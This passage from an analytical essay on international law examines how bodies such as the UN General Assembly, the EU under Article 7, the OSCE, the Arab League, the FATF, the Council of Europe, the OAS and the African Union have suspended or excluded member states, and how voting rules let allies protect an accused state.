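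The ruling formally covered one session, but its effects lasted almost twenty years. When South Africa tried to return in 1979, the Assembly rejected its credentials again. South Africa regained its place in the Assembly in June 1994, after the first election in which all adult South Africans could vote. It remained a UN member throughout and could still address the Security Council, where it took part in debates on Namibia.

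The case provides little evidence on whether exclusion changes a government's behaviour. Apartheid lasted for many years after the ruling, and nobody can isolate the effect of losing the Assembly seat, because the UN also imposed an arms embargo in 1977, other states later cut trade and finance, and resistance grew inside the country.

### Deciding which government represents China

When Chiang Kai-shek's government lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, it withdrew to Taiwan but kept China's seat at the UN, including the permanent seat on the Security Council. The communist government in Beijing controlled almost all of the country and claimed the seat. Under a 1950 General Assembly resolution, quoted in a legal opinion on Myanmar from The World Is Watching (2021), if more than one authority claims to represent a member, the Assembly is to consider the question "in the light of the Purposes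 and Principles of the Charter" and the circumstances of the case.

The Charter does not list the question of who represents a member state among the important questions that need a two-thirds majority. But Article 18(3) allows the Assembly to add categories by simple majority, and in 1961 it decided that any change in China's representation was an important question. In 1970, more members voted for seating Beijing than against it for the first time, by 51 to 49 with 25 abstentions, but the proposal failed because it fell well short of two thirds.

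The following year, 22 states, including the United States and Japan, proposed to apply the two-thirds threshold again. According to the United Nations repertory, the Assembly decided on 25 October 1971 to vote on their proposal first, then rejected it by 59 votes to 55 with 15 abstentions. If three of the 59 had voted the other way, it would have passed. The United States also asked for a separate vote on the words expelling Chiang's representatives, which might have allowed both governments to stay. The Assembly refused that request by 61 votes to 51 with 16 abstentions.

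Chiang's delegation called the rejection of the two-thirds requirement a flagrant violation of the Charter's rules on expulsion and announced that it would take no further part. The Assembly then voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the Beijing government's representatives as the only lawful ones. The resolution also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and all related organisations.

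Two thirds of the 111 votes cast is 74, so Beijing would have won even under the higher threshold if every member had voted the same way. That is uncertain, because once the two-thirds proposal had failed, everyone could see which side would win, and some governments may have preferred to join it.

How the Assembly classified the case mattered more than the voting threshold. If it had treated the removal of Chiang's government as the expulsion of a member, the Security Council would have had to recommend it, and Chiang's representative could have vetoed the recommendation. Because the Assembly treated China as one continuing member with two claimants, the Council had no vote, and Chiang's government could not block the decision that took away its permanent seat and the powers that came with it, including the veto.

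This route is open only where a rival government can plausibly claim the seat. The comparison China's representative drew in 1974 was therefore weak, because no other government was claiming South Africa's seat. But it had some basis, because the Assembly had declared in 1973 that the South African government had no right to represent the country's people, and many speakers regarded the liberation movements as the people's true representatives.

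A new government can also go without a seat if the United Nations delays choosing between rival claimants. After the military coup in Myanmar and the Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan, both in 2021, the Credentials Committee deferred its decision, and the ambassadors of the overthrown governments stayed in place.

### Denying Yugoslavia's successor the old seat

Yugoslavia broke up in 1991 and 1992. Its two remaining republics, Serbia and Montenegro, formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia in April 1992 and claimed that it was the same state and kept the same UN seat. Many other governments disputed this and held the new federation largely responsible for the war in Bosnia. The body that later became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) suspended the federation in July 1992.

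In September the Security Council declared in resolution 777 that the former Yugoslavia had ceased to exist and that the new federation could not automatically continue its membership. It recommended that the Assembly tell the federation to apply for membership and bar it from the Assembly's work in the meantime. Twelve Council members voted in favour, and China, India and Zimbabwe abstained. On 22 September the Assembly followed the recommendation by 127 votes to 6, with 26 abstentions.

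Unlike the decisions on South Africa and China, this one went through the Council, so any permanent member could have vetoed it. Russia, traditionally close to Serbia, voted for it. The Council and the Assembly avoided the conditions for suspension and expulsion. They did not have to show that the federation had persistently violated the Charter, because they reasoned that it had never inherited the seat.

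But they did not fully follow that reasoning. A state that has not inherited a seat is not a member, yet a week after the vote the UN's Legal Counsel said the Assembly had neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership. The federation could not sit in the Assembly or its subsidiary bodies, but its mission in New York stayed open and could circulate documents. The old Yugoslav flag still flew outside the building, and the seat and nameplate remained in the hall.

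This ambiguity lasted until the federation applied as a new member after the fall of its president, Slobodan Milošević, and joined on 1 November 2000. The ambiguity still had legal consequences in 2004, when the International Court of Justice dismissed cases that the federation had brought in 1999 against NATO states over their bombing campaign. The Court reasoned that the federation was not a UN member when it filed the cases and so had no access to the Court.

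The contrast with the Soviet Union shows how much this route depends on other states' attitude to the claimant. In December 1991 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, informed the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its permanent seat on the Council. Most of the other former Soviet republics had endorsed this, no member objected, and neither the Council nor the Assembly voted on it. Nobody was trying to punish Russia, although there were also legal reasons to treat the two cases differently. Russia had most of the Soviet Union's territory and about half its population, while the other Yugoslav republics contested Serbia and Montenegro's claim.

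### Suspending members from the Human Rights Council

The General Assembly created the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, in 2006. The founding resolution lets the Assembly suspend any member of the Council that commits gross and systematic violations of human rights, by a two-thirds majority of Assembly members present and voting. The Charter does not require the Security Council to take part, because the Assembly itself grants seats on the Human Rights Council and they are not a right of UN membership. For the same reason, suspension from the Human Rights Council is the legally safest route around the veto.

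The Assembly first used the power on 1 March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking protesters in Libya. It suspended Libya from the Human Rights Council without a vote, on the Council's own recommendation. Gaddafi's government had few allies left by then, and several of its diplomats had turned against it. The Assembly restored Libya's membership rights in November, after Gaddafi's fall.

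Russia's case was much more divisive. In February 2022, the Security Council called an emergency session of the Assembly on the invasion of Ukraine. Russia voted against it but could not block it, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. On 7 April, after reports of killings of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, the Assembly used that session to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions.

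| How to count Russia's suspension | Votes in favour | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for and against (the rule that applied) | 93 | 117 | 79% |
| All members that voted or abstained | 93 | 175 | 53% |
| All members of the UN | 93 | 193 | 48% |

Russia lost its rights by a wide margin, although fewer than half of the UN's members had voted for the motion. The motion would have needed 129 votes if the threshold had been two thirds of all members. Under the actual rule, 47 votes against would have defeated it. That was 23 more than Russia received, and fewer than half of the states that abstained could have supplied them. Russia had warned governments before the vote that it would regard even an abstention as unfriendly.

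Support for suspending Russia was also much lower than for condemning the invasion. On 2 March, 141 members had voted to deplore it, with 5 against and 35 abstentions. Some states that changed position argued that investigators should first establish what had happened in Bucha. Others argued that Russia should stay in a body where members could question it. A state's vote to condemn another does not reliably predict whether it will vote to exclude it.

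Immediately after the vote, Russia announced that it was leaving the Human Rights Council altogether. It stood for election again in October 2023 and lost, but 83 states voted for it. The two votes are not directly comparable, because the second was secret and on a different question, but considerably more states may have sympathised with Russia than the 24 that had openly voted in its favour.

### What each route took away

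| Case | Who decided, and by what majority | Could a permanent member veto it? | What the state or government lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1971 | Assembly, simple majority | No | Chiang's government lost every UN seat | China's membership and veto, which passed to Beijing |
| South Africa, 1974 | Assembly, simple majority | No | Its place in the Assembly | Membership, and a hearing in the Security Council |
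| Yugoslavia, 1992 | Security Council, then the Assembly | Yes | The old seat and a place in the Assembly | Its mission, and an unclear legal status |
| Libya, 2011, and Russia, 2022 | Assembly, two thirds of votes cast | No | Rights in the Human Rights Council | All rights of UN membership |

None of the routes that avoided the veto took away a state's UN membership. The losses ranged from all representation at the UN, for Chiang's government, to a seat on one 47-member committee. The Assembly has never used its control over credentials to shut out a permanent member that faced no rival government. If it did, the state would lose its right to speak and vote in the Assembly but keep its veto in the Security Council, where the UN takes its binding decisions on peace and security.

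### Calls to exclude Russia and Israel

Since 2022 Ukraine has pressed for Russia's removal. In April 2022 President Volodymyr Zelensky told the Security Council that it should remove Russia, or dissolve itself if it could not act. In December 2022 Ukraine's foreign ministry called on members to deprive Russia of its permanent seat and exclude it from the UN. Because Russia can veto expulsion under Article 6, the ministry instead challenged its succession to the Soviet seat. It argued that Russia had never been admitted under the Charter's procedure, and that the Charter still names the Soviet Union as the permanent member.

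This argument would apply to Russia the reasoning used against Yugoslavia in 1992. But it comes very late, because other members had accepted Russia in the seat for three decades. Ukraine itself was among the former Soviet republics that supported Russia's claim in December 1991. A challenge to Russia's credentials would face the Legal Counsel's objection of 1970, since no rival government claims to represent Russia. The vote of April 2022 also gives little reason to think a majority of members would want to try.

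Calls to exclude Israel grew during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. In October 2024 Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, said that members should consider suspending Israel's credentials. The following month Arab and Muslim states, meeting in Riyadh, agreed to seek support for freezing Israel's participation in the General Assembly. At a summit in Doha in September 2025, they called for coordinated efforts to suspend its membership.

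Israel has no veto of its own and relies on the American one, which cannot stop a vote on credentials, so the Assembly could in principle exclude Israel as it did South Africa. Iran and several Arab states tried repeatedly in the 1980s, but each time the Assembly voted not to act on the challenge. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, warned that if the Assembly excluded Israel, the United States would leave the Assembly and withhold its payments. Congress wrote a similar threat into law the following year. The United States is assessed for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so the members that could outvote it would have to decide whether excluding Israel was worth losing that money.

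## Unanimity without the accused state

Some organisations leave the accused state out of the decision on its exclusion but require all the other members to agree. As under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a single member can then protect the accused state by blocking its exclusion, however few votes that member has.

The rule is harder to satisfy in a larger body. Suppose each of the other members has an independent 2 per cent chance of objecting. In the European Union, which has 27 members, the chance that none of the other 26 objects is 0.98²⁶, or about 59 per cent. In the OSCE, which has 57 participating states, it is 0.98⁵⁶, or about 32 per cent. In practice the chances are neither equal nor independent, because governments usually know who the accused state's friends are, and one firm ally is enough to block a decision in a body of any size.

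Two accused states can also protect each other. Each has a selfish reason to do so, because it would lose its own protector if the other lost its vote.

### The three stages of the EU's Article 7

The European Union cannot expel a member, so its heaviest penalty for a breach of its basic values, such as democracy and the rule of law, is to use Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* to suspend some of the member's rights.

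In the first stage, the Council, where ministers of the member states meet, may warn a state by determining that there is a "clear risk of a serious breach". It must hear the accused state first and may send it recommendations. In the second stage, the European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government, may find that a "serious and persistent breach" exists, after inviting the state to submit its observations. The Council can suspend the state's rights, including its right to vote, only after that finding.

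Under Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the accused state does not vote, and it does not count towards the one third of members that can make a proposal or the four fifths that can issue a warning. The qualified majority for suspending rights is 72 per cent of the other states, representing 65 per cent of their population, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025). With 26 states left to decide, the rules work out as follows.

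| Stage | Who may propose it | States needed | States that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, Article 7(1) | Nine states, the European Parliament or the Commission | 21 | 6 |
| Finding of a breach, Article 7(2) | Nine states or the Commission | All that do not abstain | 1 |
| Suspension of rights, Article 7(3) | The treaty does not specify | 19, with 65% of the population | 8, or fewer with more than 35% of the population |

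The Parliament must also consent to the warning and the finding, by two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members. It can propose the warning but not the finding.

At the first stage, a warning needs the votes of four fifths of the Council's members, so six governments can block one by abstaining, without defending the accused state in public. At the second stage, Article 354 provides that abstentions do not prevent a finding, so a government that wants to protect the accused state has to vote against the finding openly.

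Once the European Council has found a breach, a single ally can no longer protect the accused state, because the Council can impose, change or lift the suspension by qualified majority. The Council also leaves the suspended state out of the total when it takes other decisions by qualified majority, so the loss of that state's vote does not make those decisions harder to reach. The only unanimous vote comes in the middle of the procedure, and neither of the two cases brought so far has reached it.

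### Poland and Hungary

In January 2016, almost two years before the Commission started a case against Poland, Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said on the radio that his country would never support sanctions against Poland. The Polish government was then in dispute with the Commission over Poland's constitutional court and the media. cep's *Orban says Hungary would veto any EU sanctions against Poland*, which quotes Reuters, adds that the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said a day earlier that there was little prospect of invoking Article 7.

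The Commission invoked Article 7 against Poland in December 2017, over laws that it said let the government interfere systematically with the courts. Within days Orbán called the proceedings pointless because Hungary would form an "insurmountable roadblock", according to DW's *Hungary will block punitive action on Poland* (2017).

Hungary's own case began on 12 September 2018, when the Parliament asked the Council to issue a warning. The Parliament had never used this power before, according to PISM's *European Parliament Triggers Article 7 against Hungary*. On the same day, the Polish foreign ministry announced that Poland would vote against any sanctions on Hungary, EUobserver reported. In the Hungarian government's *Hungary will not vote through any sanctions against Poland*, Foreign Minister Péter Szijjártó said that he and his Polish counterpart had assured each other of their countries'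 support.

*Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* (Verfassungsblog, 2016), by Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of law and politics, proposed a way to break up this alliance. She wanted the EU to start the warning stage against both countries at once. Neither could block a warning to the other, because a warning needs only four fifths of the Council. She then argued that a state which had received a warning should have no vote on sanctions against another. She wrote that everyone assumed a state could not judge its own case, although the treaty did not say so, and that the same logic should extend to a second state accused of the same thing.

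The treaty does say so, as Manuel Müller replied in a comment on the article. Article 354 bars "the Member State in question" from voting and mentions no other state with a pending case. Müller agreed that the proposal suited the purpose of Article 7 but thought it would be hard to base on the wording.

Like Scheppele, Painot concludes in *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool* that two accused states' votes for each other should not count, but for a different reason. Painot relies on *effet utile*, the principle of interpreting a doubtful provision in the way that makes it effective. If two accused states could always save each other, Article 7 could never lead to a sanction against either.

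That principle applies only where the text is unclear, and Article 354 is fairly clear. Taking away a state's vote on another member because of a warning would also be a large step, since a warning establishes only a risk. The EU could amend its treaties to exclude a second accused state from the vote, but every member would have to ratify the amendment, including the states that would lose their votes.

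The United Kingdom was still a member, so each warning under Scheppele's plan would have needed the support of 22 of the other 27 governments. The Council never issued a warning against either country. XpatLoop's *EC Still Shares Concerns that Triggered Article 7 Procedure Against Hungary* (2025) reports that the Council had held nine formal hearings on Hungary by November 2025, when the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said there had been no progress on most of the Commission's concerns.

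The promised vetoes cannot explain that failure, because one ally cannot block a warning. *No majority among EU countries to sanction Hungary over rule of law* (Zsiros, 2025) reports that an EU diplomat said in May 2025 that there was no clear majority for either a warning or sanctions. CEPS (2026), a research institute in Brussels, blames a lack of political will. Orbán's party belonged for years to the European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament. The group stood by him for a decade to keep its dominance in the EU's institutions. Even after he left it, governments did not want to risk tougher sanctions.

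Still, the expected veto probably weakened the first stage too. A government that issues a warning damages its relations with the accused state, and it gains less from the warning if everyone knows that no penalty can follow.

Hungary could look to Slovakia as well as Poland for a veto. Donald Tusk's government replaced Poland's nationalist one in December 2023, and by January 2024 the Slovak prime minister, Robert Fico, was saying that while he was in office he would never let a country be punished for defending its sovereignty. Slovakia faced no Article 7 case itself, so Scheppele's plan would not have removed its vote.

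The EU did withhold money from Hungary, about €18 billion as of November 2025, of which €1 billion was permanently lost. The Commission and the Council acted under funding rules that do not require unanimity, so neither Poland nor Slovakia could block them alone.

### Ending the case after Hungary's election

Both cases depended on elections in the accused state. After the change of government in Poland, the Commission withdrew its proposal on 29 May 2024 (*Withdrawal of the reasoned proposal under Article 7(1) TEU procedure concerning Poland*, 2024). In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán on 12 April 2026 and won 141 of the 199 seats, according to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026). That gave it the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

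The procedure applies to Hungary, not to a particular government, so Magyar inherited it. The Commission ended Poland's case but cannot end this one. *У Єврокомісії нагадали, що не можуть самі зняти процедуру проти Угорщини* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site Європейська правда, reports that McGrath explained in October 2026 that only the Parliament, which had started the procedure, or the Council could end it.

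The Parliament needs a two-thirds majority, which *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026) puts at 480 of 719 members. Fewer would be enough if some members abstained or stayed away, because Article 354 bases the two-thirds on votes cast. The EPP, which Tisza has joined, has 184 members. Three groups further to the right have almost 200 in total and have always opposed Article 7 as interference in national politics. If all 719 members voted, these four groups would need about 100 more votes from the Socialists, the liberals or the left.

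By November Magyar's government had changed more than a hundred laws and the EU had released billions of euros, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*. In *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, the EPP Group argued that Hungary was no longer in breach. Others wanted more proof. The Parliament's checklist included repealing Orbán's law restricting children's access to material on homosexuality and gender transition, but as of September the government had neither repealed it nor said that it would.

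When the Parliament debated the case on 24 November 2026, there did not yet appear to be a two-thirds majority for closing it. tportal counted the liberals among the groups that thought it was too early to do so. But *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that one leading liberal, Sophie Wilmès, suggested reconsidering the case to send Hungary an encouraging message, though not "a blank cheque". A vote was due in December.

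The alliances had partly reversed. Kinga Gál of Orbán's party told the Parliament that her group had always rejected the case as blackmail, so it would probably vote to release Magyar. But she also spoke of political trials under his government. The socialist Klára Dobrev, an opponent of Orbán, warned that what had happened in Hungary could happen again.

Dobrev also argued that Orbán's system collapsed because the EU cut off its money in 2022. More than three years passed between the freeze and the election, so the freeze can explain the collapse only in part, if at all. But losing funds could plausibly have made the government unpopular, whereas the Article 7 hearings had taken nothing away from Hungary.

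### The League of Nations and the Soviet Union

The accused state's vote made a difference in the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, before the League ever expelled a member. In October 1931 the League's Council voted 13 to 1 for a resolution calling on Japan to withdraw its troops in Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against, which defeated the resolution because the article of the League's Covenant it was proposed under required unanimity, including the parties. In February 1933 the League's Assembly acted under a different article, which did not count the parties' votes. It voted 42 to 1, with Siam abstaining, to adopt a report rejecting Japan's position. Japan walked out and gave notice that it was leaving the League.

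Article 16(4) of the League of Nations Covenant allowed the Council to expel a member that had violated the Covenant. Expulsion required the agreement of "the Representatives of all the other Members of the League represented thereon", so the accused state could not veto it.

The League used this power once, against the Soviet Union. Soviet forces invaded Finland on 30 November 1939, and Finland appealed to the League three days later. The Soviet government refused to attend, claiming that it was not at war with Finland, because it had signed a treaty with a Finnish communist government that it had just set up. On 14 December the Assembly condemned the invasion, and the Council declared later that day that the Soviet Union had placed itself outside the League and was therefore no longer a member. The American states used almost the same formula to exclude Cuba in 1962.

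| Position in the Council | Members |
|---|---|
| In favour | Belgium, Bolivia, Britain, the Dominican Republic, Egypt, France, South Africa |
| Abstained | China, Finland, Greece, Yugoslavia |
| Absent | Iran, Peru, the Soviet Union |

Whether the expulsion vote was unanimous depends on how one reads Article 16(4). Nobody voted against, and the League normally ignored abstentions and absences when determining unanimity, so the expulsion was valid under that practice. But the Covenant's general rule on unanimity referred to members represented "at the meeting", while Article 16(4) referred to members represented on the Council. Iran and Peru had seats on the Council but their delegates stayed away, and four other members abstained. On a literal reading, only seven of the thirteen members other than the accused gave the required agreement.

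The literal reading seems better, since the drafters chose different words for a far more serious decision. That reading had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union did not try to keep its seat and no court considered the question.

Any of the six could have removed the doubt by voting no, but even the Soviet Union's sympathisers on the Council were unwilling to defend it openly. China had a strong reason to vote no, since it depended on Soviet arms in its war against Japan, but it abstained. Germany, which had signed a pact with the Soviet Union in August, had left the League years earlier and had no vote.

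The expulsion did not stop the war. In March 1940 Finland had to make peace and cede roughly a tenth of its territory. The League gave up little by removing a state that already ignored it, but it lost what contact it had with one of the great powers. Dzehtsiarou and Coffey mention this loss of contact as a common argument against expulsion from global bodies and cite the Soviet Union as one of very few examples.

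### Consensus minus one in the OSCE

The OSCE takes nearly all its decisions by consensus, which includes the state concerned. In January 1992, when it was still called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, its members agreed that they could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments. Without that consent, they can only make political declarations or take other political steps, and these must apply outside that state's territory.

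The states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) used unanimity without the accused state against the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. On 8 July 1992 they barred it from the summit that opened in Helsinki the next day and from later meetings. Russia could have blocked the decision by objecting, but it did not. Its new government was seeking good relations with the West, and no other state was willing to object alone to protect Yugoslavia.

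The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia's exclusion from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (later the OSCE) lasted until November 2000. The organisation had sent observers to Kosovo and two other regions of Serbia in 1992. When their mandate expired in the summer of 1993, Yugoslavia refused to renew it without regaining its seat, and the observers had to leave. Excluding a state can therefore lead it to withdraw permission for the organisation's work inside its borders.

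In December 1992 the members went further and agreed that they could direct two states in a dispute to seek conciliation even if both objected. Diplomats call this consensus minus two. It covers only conciliation, so it would not have stopped two accused states from protecting each other. But it shows that drafters can exclude more than one interested party from a decision.

The other members could not use consensus minus one to expel Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although Ukraine called for its exclusion. Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, could block the decision alone. Some other governments also preferred to keep Russia in one of the few security organisations where they still met it.

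One reliable ally protected Russia's seat and therefore also its veto over ordinary decisions, which the exception for grave violations does not cover. In March 2022 Russia blocked an extension of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, which had observed the conflict in the east since 2014. It later prevented Estonia from chairing the organisation in 2024 and held up the budget.

The other members worked around Russia where they could. Forty-five states used the Moscow Mechanism, a procedure that does not require consensus, to send experts to investigate violations in Ukraine. In November 2022 the OSCE started a new programme in Ukraine paid for by voluntary contributions, because its members had not agreed to fund one from the budget. Poland, which chaired the organisation that year, refused to let the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, into the country for the annual ministerial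 meeting, although a lower-ranking Russian delegation took part.

### Syria and the Arab League

Article 18 of the Arab League's charter also requires a "unanimous decision of the states, not counting the state concerned" to remove a member (quoted in Hardt and Sasley, 2018, *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension*). In 2011 the League excluded Syria even though two other members voted against it.

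President Bashar al-Assad's forces had been attacking protesters since March. On 2 November his government accepted an Arab peace plan, but the violence continued. On 12 November, 18 of the League's 22 members voted to suspend Syria from its meetings. Syria, Lebanon and Yemen voted against, and Iraq abstained.

| How to count the vote on Syria | Result |
|---|---|
| Unanimity without the accused state, as in Article 18 | Fails, with two votes against |
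| Two thirds of all 22 members | Passes, with 18 votes where 15 are enough |

Yemen's government was itself facing mass protests and had used force against them. A government that expects to be accused next has much the same interest in protecting the accused state as Hungary had in protecting Poland, even without a pending case or a promise of support in return. Syria also had powerful allies in Lebanon's government.

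Syria's representative called the decision a violation of the charter. The League argued that it had suspended the participation of Syrian delegations, while Article 18 deals with a state's separation from the organisation. The UN General Assembly had drawn a similar, doubtful distinction when it barred South Africa's delegation. A unanimity rule protects the accused state only if the majority respects it. Syria had no court to appeal to, and the two states protecting it could not make the other 18 admit its delegates.

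The League went further in March 2013 and let the Syrian opposition take the country's seat at a summit in Doha. The opposition soon lost the seat, which then stayed empty. On 7 May 2023 the foreign ministers readmitted Assad's government, which by then controlled most of the country and had not carried out the 2011 plan. Qatar still opposed normal relations with Assad but said it would not obstruct an Arab consensus. Assad attended the next summit twelve days later. His government fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024.

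Unanimity only partly explains why some regional bodies exclude members more often than others. *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) lists ten suspensions by the African Union between 1991 and 2014, two by the Arab League, one by the Organization of American States and none by the European Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Nine of the African Union's ten followed a coup or another unconstitutional change of government, which is easier to establish than a gradual decline of the rule of law. A coup also removes the leader whom other heads of government knew and might have protected.

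The African Union's voting rule also helps it suspend members. Its Peace and Security Council has only 15 members, and a state whose situation it is discussing takes no part. The council seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails, so an ally of the accused state on the council can delay a suspension but cannot veto it.

### Russia and the Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members and decides by consensus. On 24 February 2023, a year after Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia, its first suspension of any member. It had barred Russia from leading or advisory roles the year before.

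Ukraine also campaigned unsuccessfully in 2023 and 2024 for the FATF to put Russia on its blacklist, which then consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF meets in private and does not publish who objects, but China and India were reportedly among the opponents.

The two measures differed most in how they affected the other members. Suspension barred Russia from the FATF's meetings and documents but required nothing of banks. Russia remained bound by the standards and kept its place in the FATF's regional partner body for Eurasia. Blacklisting would have led banks around the world to scrutinise or refuse payments involving Russia, directly affecting countries that bought its oil, gas or weapons. Russia reportedly warned India and others that their energy and defence deals were at risk if they allowed the blacklisting.

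Opponents of blacklisting Russia also had a respectable argument. The list is for countries with seriously defective controls on money laundering, and the FATF's 2019 evaluation of Russia had been fairly favourable. Ukraine replied that Russia was financing a war, evading sanctions and dealing with blacklisted North Korea and Iran. The suspension was less open to this objection because the FATF based it on Russia's breach of the organisation's principles of cooperation and did not have to find fault with Russia's banking controls.

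The suspension harmed Russia's trading partners so little that they could accept it without objecting, but blacklisting would have harmed them as well as Russia. When blacklisting was considered, Russia could no longer attend the meetings or object on its own behalf, so the opposition had to come from other members.

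## Exclusion by supermajority, and what it achieved

When two thirds of the members can exclude a state, one ally is not enough to protect it. The Council of Europe, the Organization of American States (OAS) and the African Union all have such rules and have used them. Their cases provide some evidence of what a body gains and loses by excluding a member.

### Russia's removal from the Council of Europe

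Article 7 of the Council of Europe's Statute lets a member leave by giving notice, and Article 8 lets the Committee of Ministers suspend or expel one. Article 20 requires unanimity for some of the Committee's decisions, but suspension and expulsion need only two thirds of the votes cast, as long as the votes in favour also make up a majority of all members. The Council had 47 members in February 2022. If all of them voted, suspending or expelling a member required 32 votes, so 16 members could block it.

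On 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the Committee called on Russia to stop. It suspended Russia's rights of representation the next day. Buscemi could not give a vote count, but Armenia was reportedly the only member to join Russia in voting against. Under the EU's rule for finding a serious breach, Armenia's vote alone would have prevented the suspension.

On 15 March the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, advised the Committee to ask Russia to leave at once and to end its membership if it refused. Russia gave notice of withdrawal the same day, but under Article 7 it would have remained a member until 31 December. On 16 March, 20 days after the invasion, the Committee decided that Russia had ceased to be a member.

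Article 8 of the Council of Europe's Statute does not make clear whether the Committee of Ministers may expel a state that has already given notice of withdrawal, as Magliveras notes in Völkerrechtsblog. He thinks the difference between expulsion and withdrawal matters mainly for how people interpret the departure. An expelled state has been punished, while one that withdraws can claim to be defending its interests. Russia's foreign ministry made that claim, accusing EU and NATO countries of turning the Council into a tool of anti-Russian policy.

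Greece had already avoided expulsion by leaving. After a military coup in 1967, the Assembly recommended suspending or expelling Greece if it had not restored democracy by the spring of 1969. The deadline passed, and in December Greece withdrew before the Committee could vote. *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding* describes the withdrawal as a way of saving face (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024). Greece rejoined in November 1974, after the military government had fallen.

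Russia's expulsion also removed it from the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets individuals take a government to the European Court of Human Rights. The Convention stopped applying to Russia six months later, on 16 September 2022, and the Court can hear complaints only about what Russia did up to that date. Russians had brought more cases than the citizens of any other member, and more than 17,000 applications against Russia were pending when the Convention stopped applying.

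The Court has continued to decide these older cases. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014. But Russia had stopped taking part in the proceedings, and it does not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, under a law it passed that June.

The Committee's decision may not have deprived Russians of much of the Court's protection. In its notice of withdrawal, Russia also said it intended to leave the Convention, which requires six months' notice. If it had formally given that notice the same week, the Court would have lost jurisdiction at almost the same time as it did.

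### Cuba and Honduras

The foreign ministers of the OAS met at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in January 1962 to decide what to do about Cuba. The other 20 members agreed that Marxism-Leninism was incompatible with the inter-American system, but only 14 voted to exclude Cuba's government. Cuba voted against, and Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Ecuador and Mexico abstained.

The decision needed the votes of two thirds of all 21 members, or 14, and received exactly that many, so any supporter could have defeated it by abstaining. Haiti's government reportedly got a promise of American aid in return for its vote. Latin America's three most populous states were among those that abstained, but each had only one vote.

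The OAS Charter had no clause on expulsion, so the ministers excluded Cuba's "present government" and left the state formally a member. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, an OAS organ, therefore considered Cuba still bound by its human rights obligations and continued to report on it. Cuba denied the Commission's authority and did not let it visit.

Exclusion did not loosen Cuba's ties with the Soviet Union, which placed nuclear missiles on the island later in 1962. But the two countries were already allies, and Cuba had other reasons to seek protection, above all the American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. In June 2009 the members of the OAS revoked the 1962 decision by consensus, but Cuba said it had no interest in returning.

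They took that decision at a meeting in Honduras. Less than four weeks later, Honduran soldiers seized the president, Manuel Zelaya, and flew him out of the country. By then the OAS had an express suspension clause, adopted in 1992 and in force since 1997. It allows two thirds of the members to suspend a state if its democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force and diplomacy has failed.

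The interim government tried to withdraw on 3 July by renouncing the Charter, but the OAS disregarded the notice because it did not recognise that government. The next day all 33 other active members voted to suspend Honduras. The new clause removed the legal objection that had divided members in 1962, but it was not the only reason they were united, since every elected president had an interest in condemning a coup.

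Honduras remained bound by its human rights obligations during the suspension, and the Inter-American Commission visited the country in August 2009. But the OAS did not achieve its main aim of returning Zelaya to office, and Hondurans elected a new president that November. In June 2011, days after Zelaya returned from exile, the OAS readmitted Honduras, with only Ecuador voting against. The suspension may have helped to bring him home, but foreign governments had also frozen aid, and several Latin American states had mediated.

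### Suspension after coups in Africa

The African Union's founding treaty bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from participating in its activities. After a coup, the members of its Peace and Security Council therefore have to agree only that the coup took place, not on a penalty. This makes suspension almost automatic and very fast. According to the dates in Hardt and Sasley, the Union suspended Mauritania one day after its 2005 coup and three days after its 2008 coup, and Niger one day after its February 2010 coup.

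A suspended member still has to pay its contributions and obey the Union's mandatory decisions (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *The Punishment Phase*, 2014). The Union also stays in diplomatic contact and often sends envoys to negotiate a return to elected government.

Members sometimes avoid suspending a state by not calling a seizure of power a coup. The African Union did not suspend Zimbabwe in 2017, when the army forced out President Robert Mugabe, or Chad in 2021, when a military council led by the late president's son took over. Chad's army was an important partner in the fight against Islamist insurgents in the region.

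Other organisations are less consistent. When Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, lost power in 2004, the Caribbean Community suspended Haiti but the OAS did not. *Who Is Punished?* (Donno 2010) also found that regional organisations vary greatly in whether they respond to violations of democratic norms, even in democratic regions.

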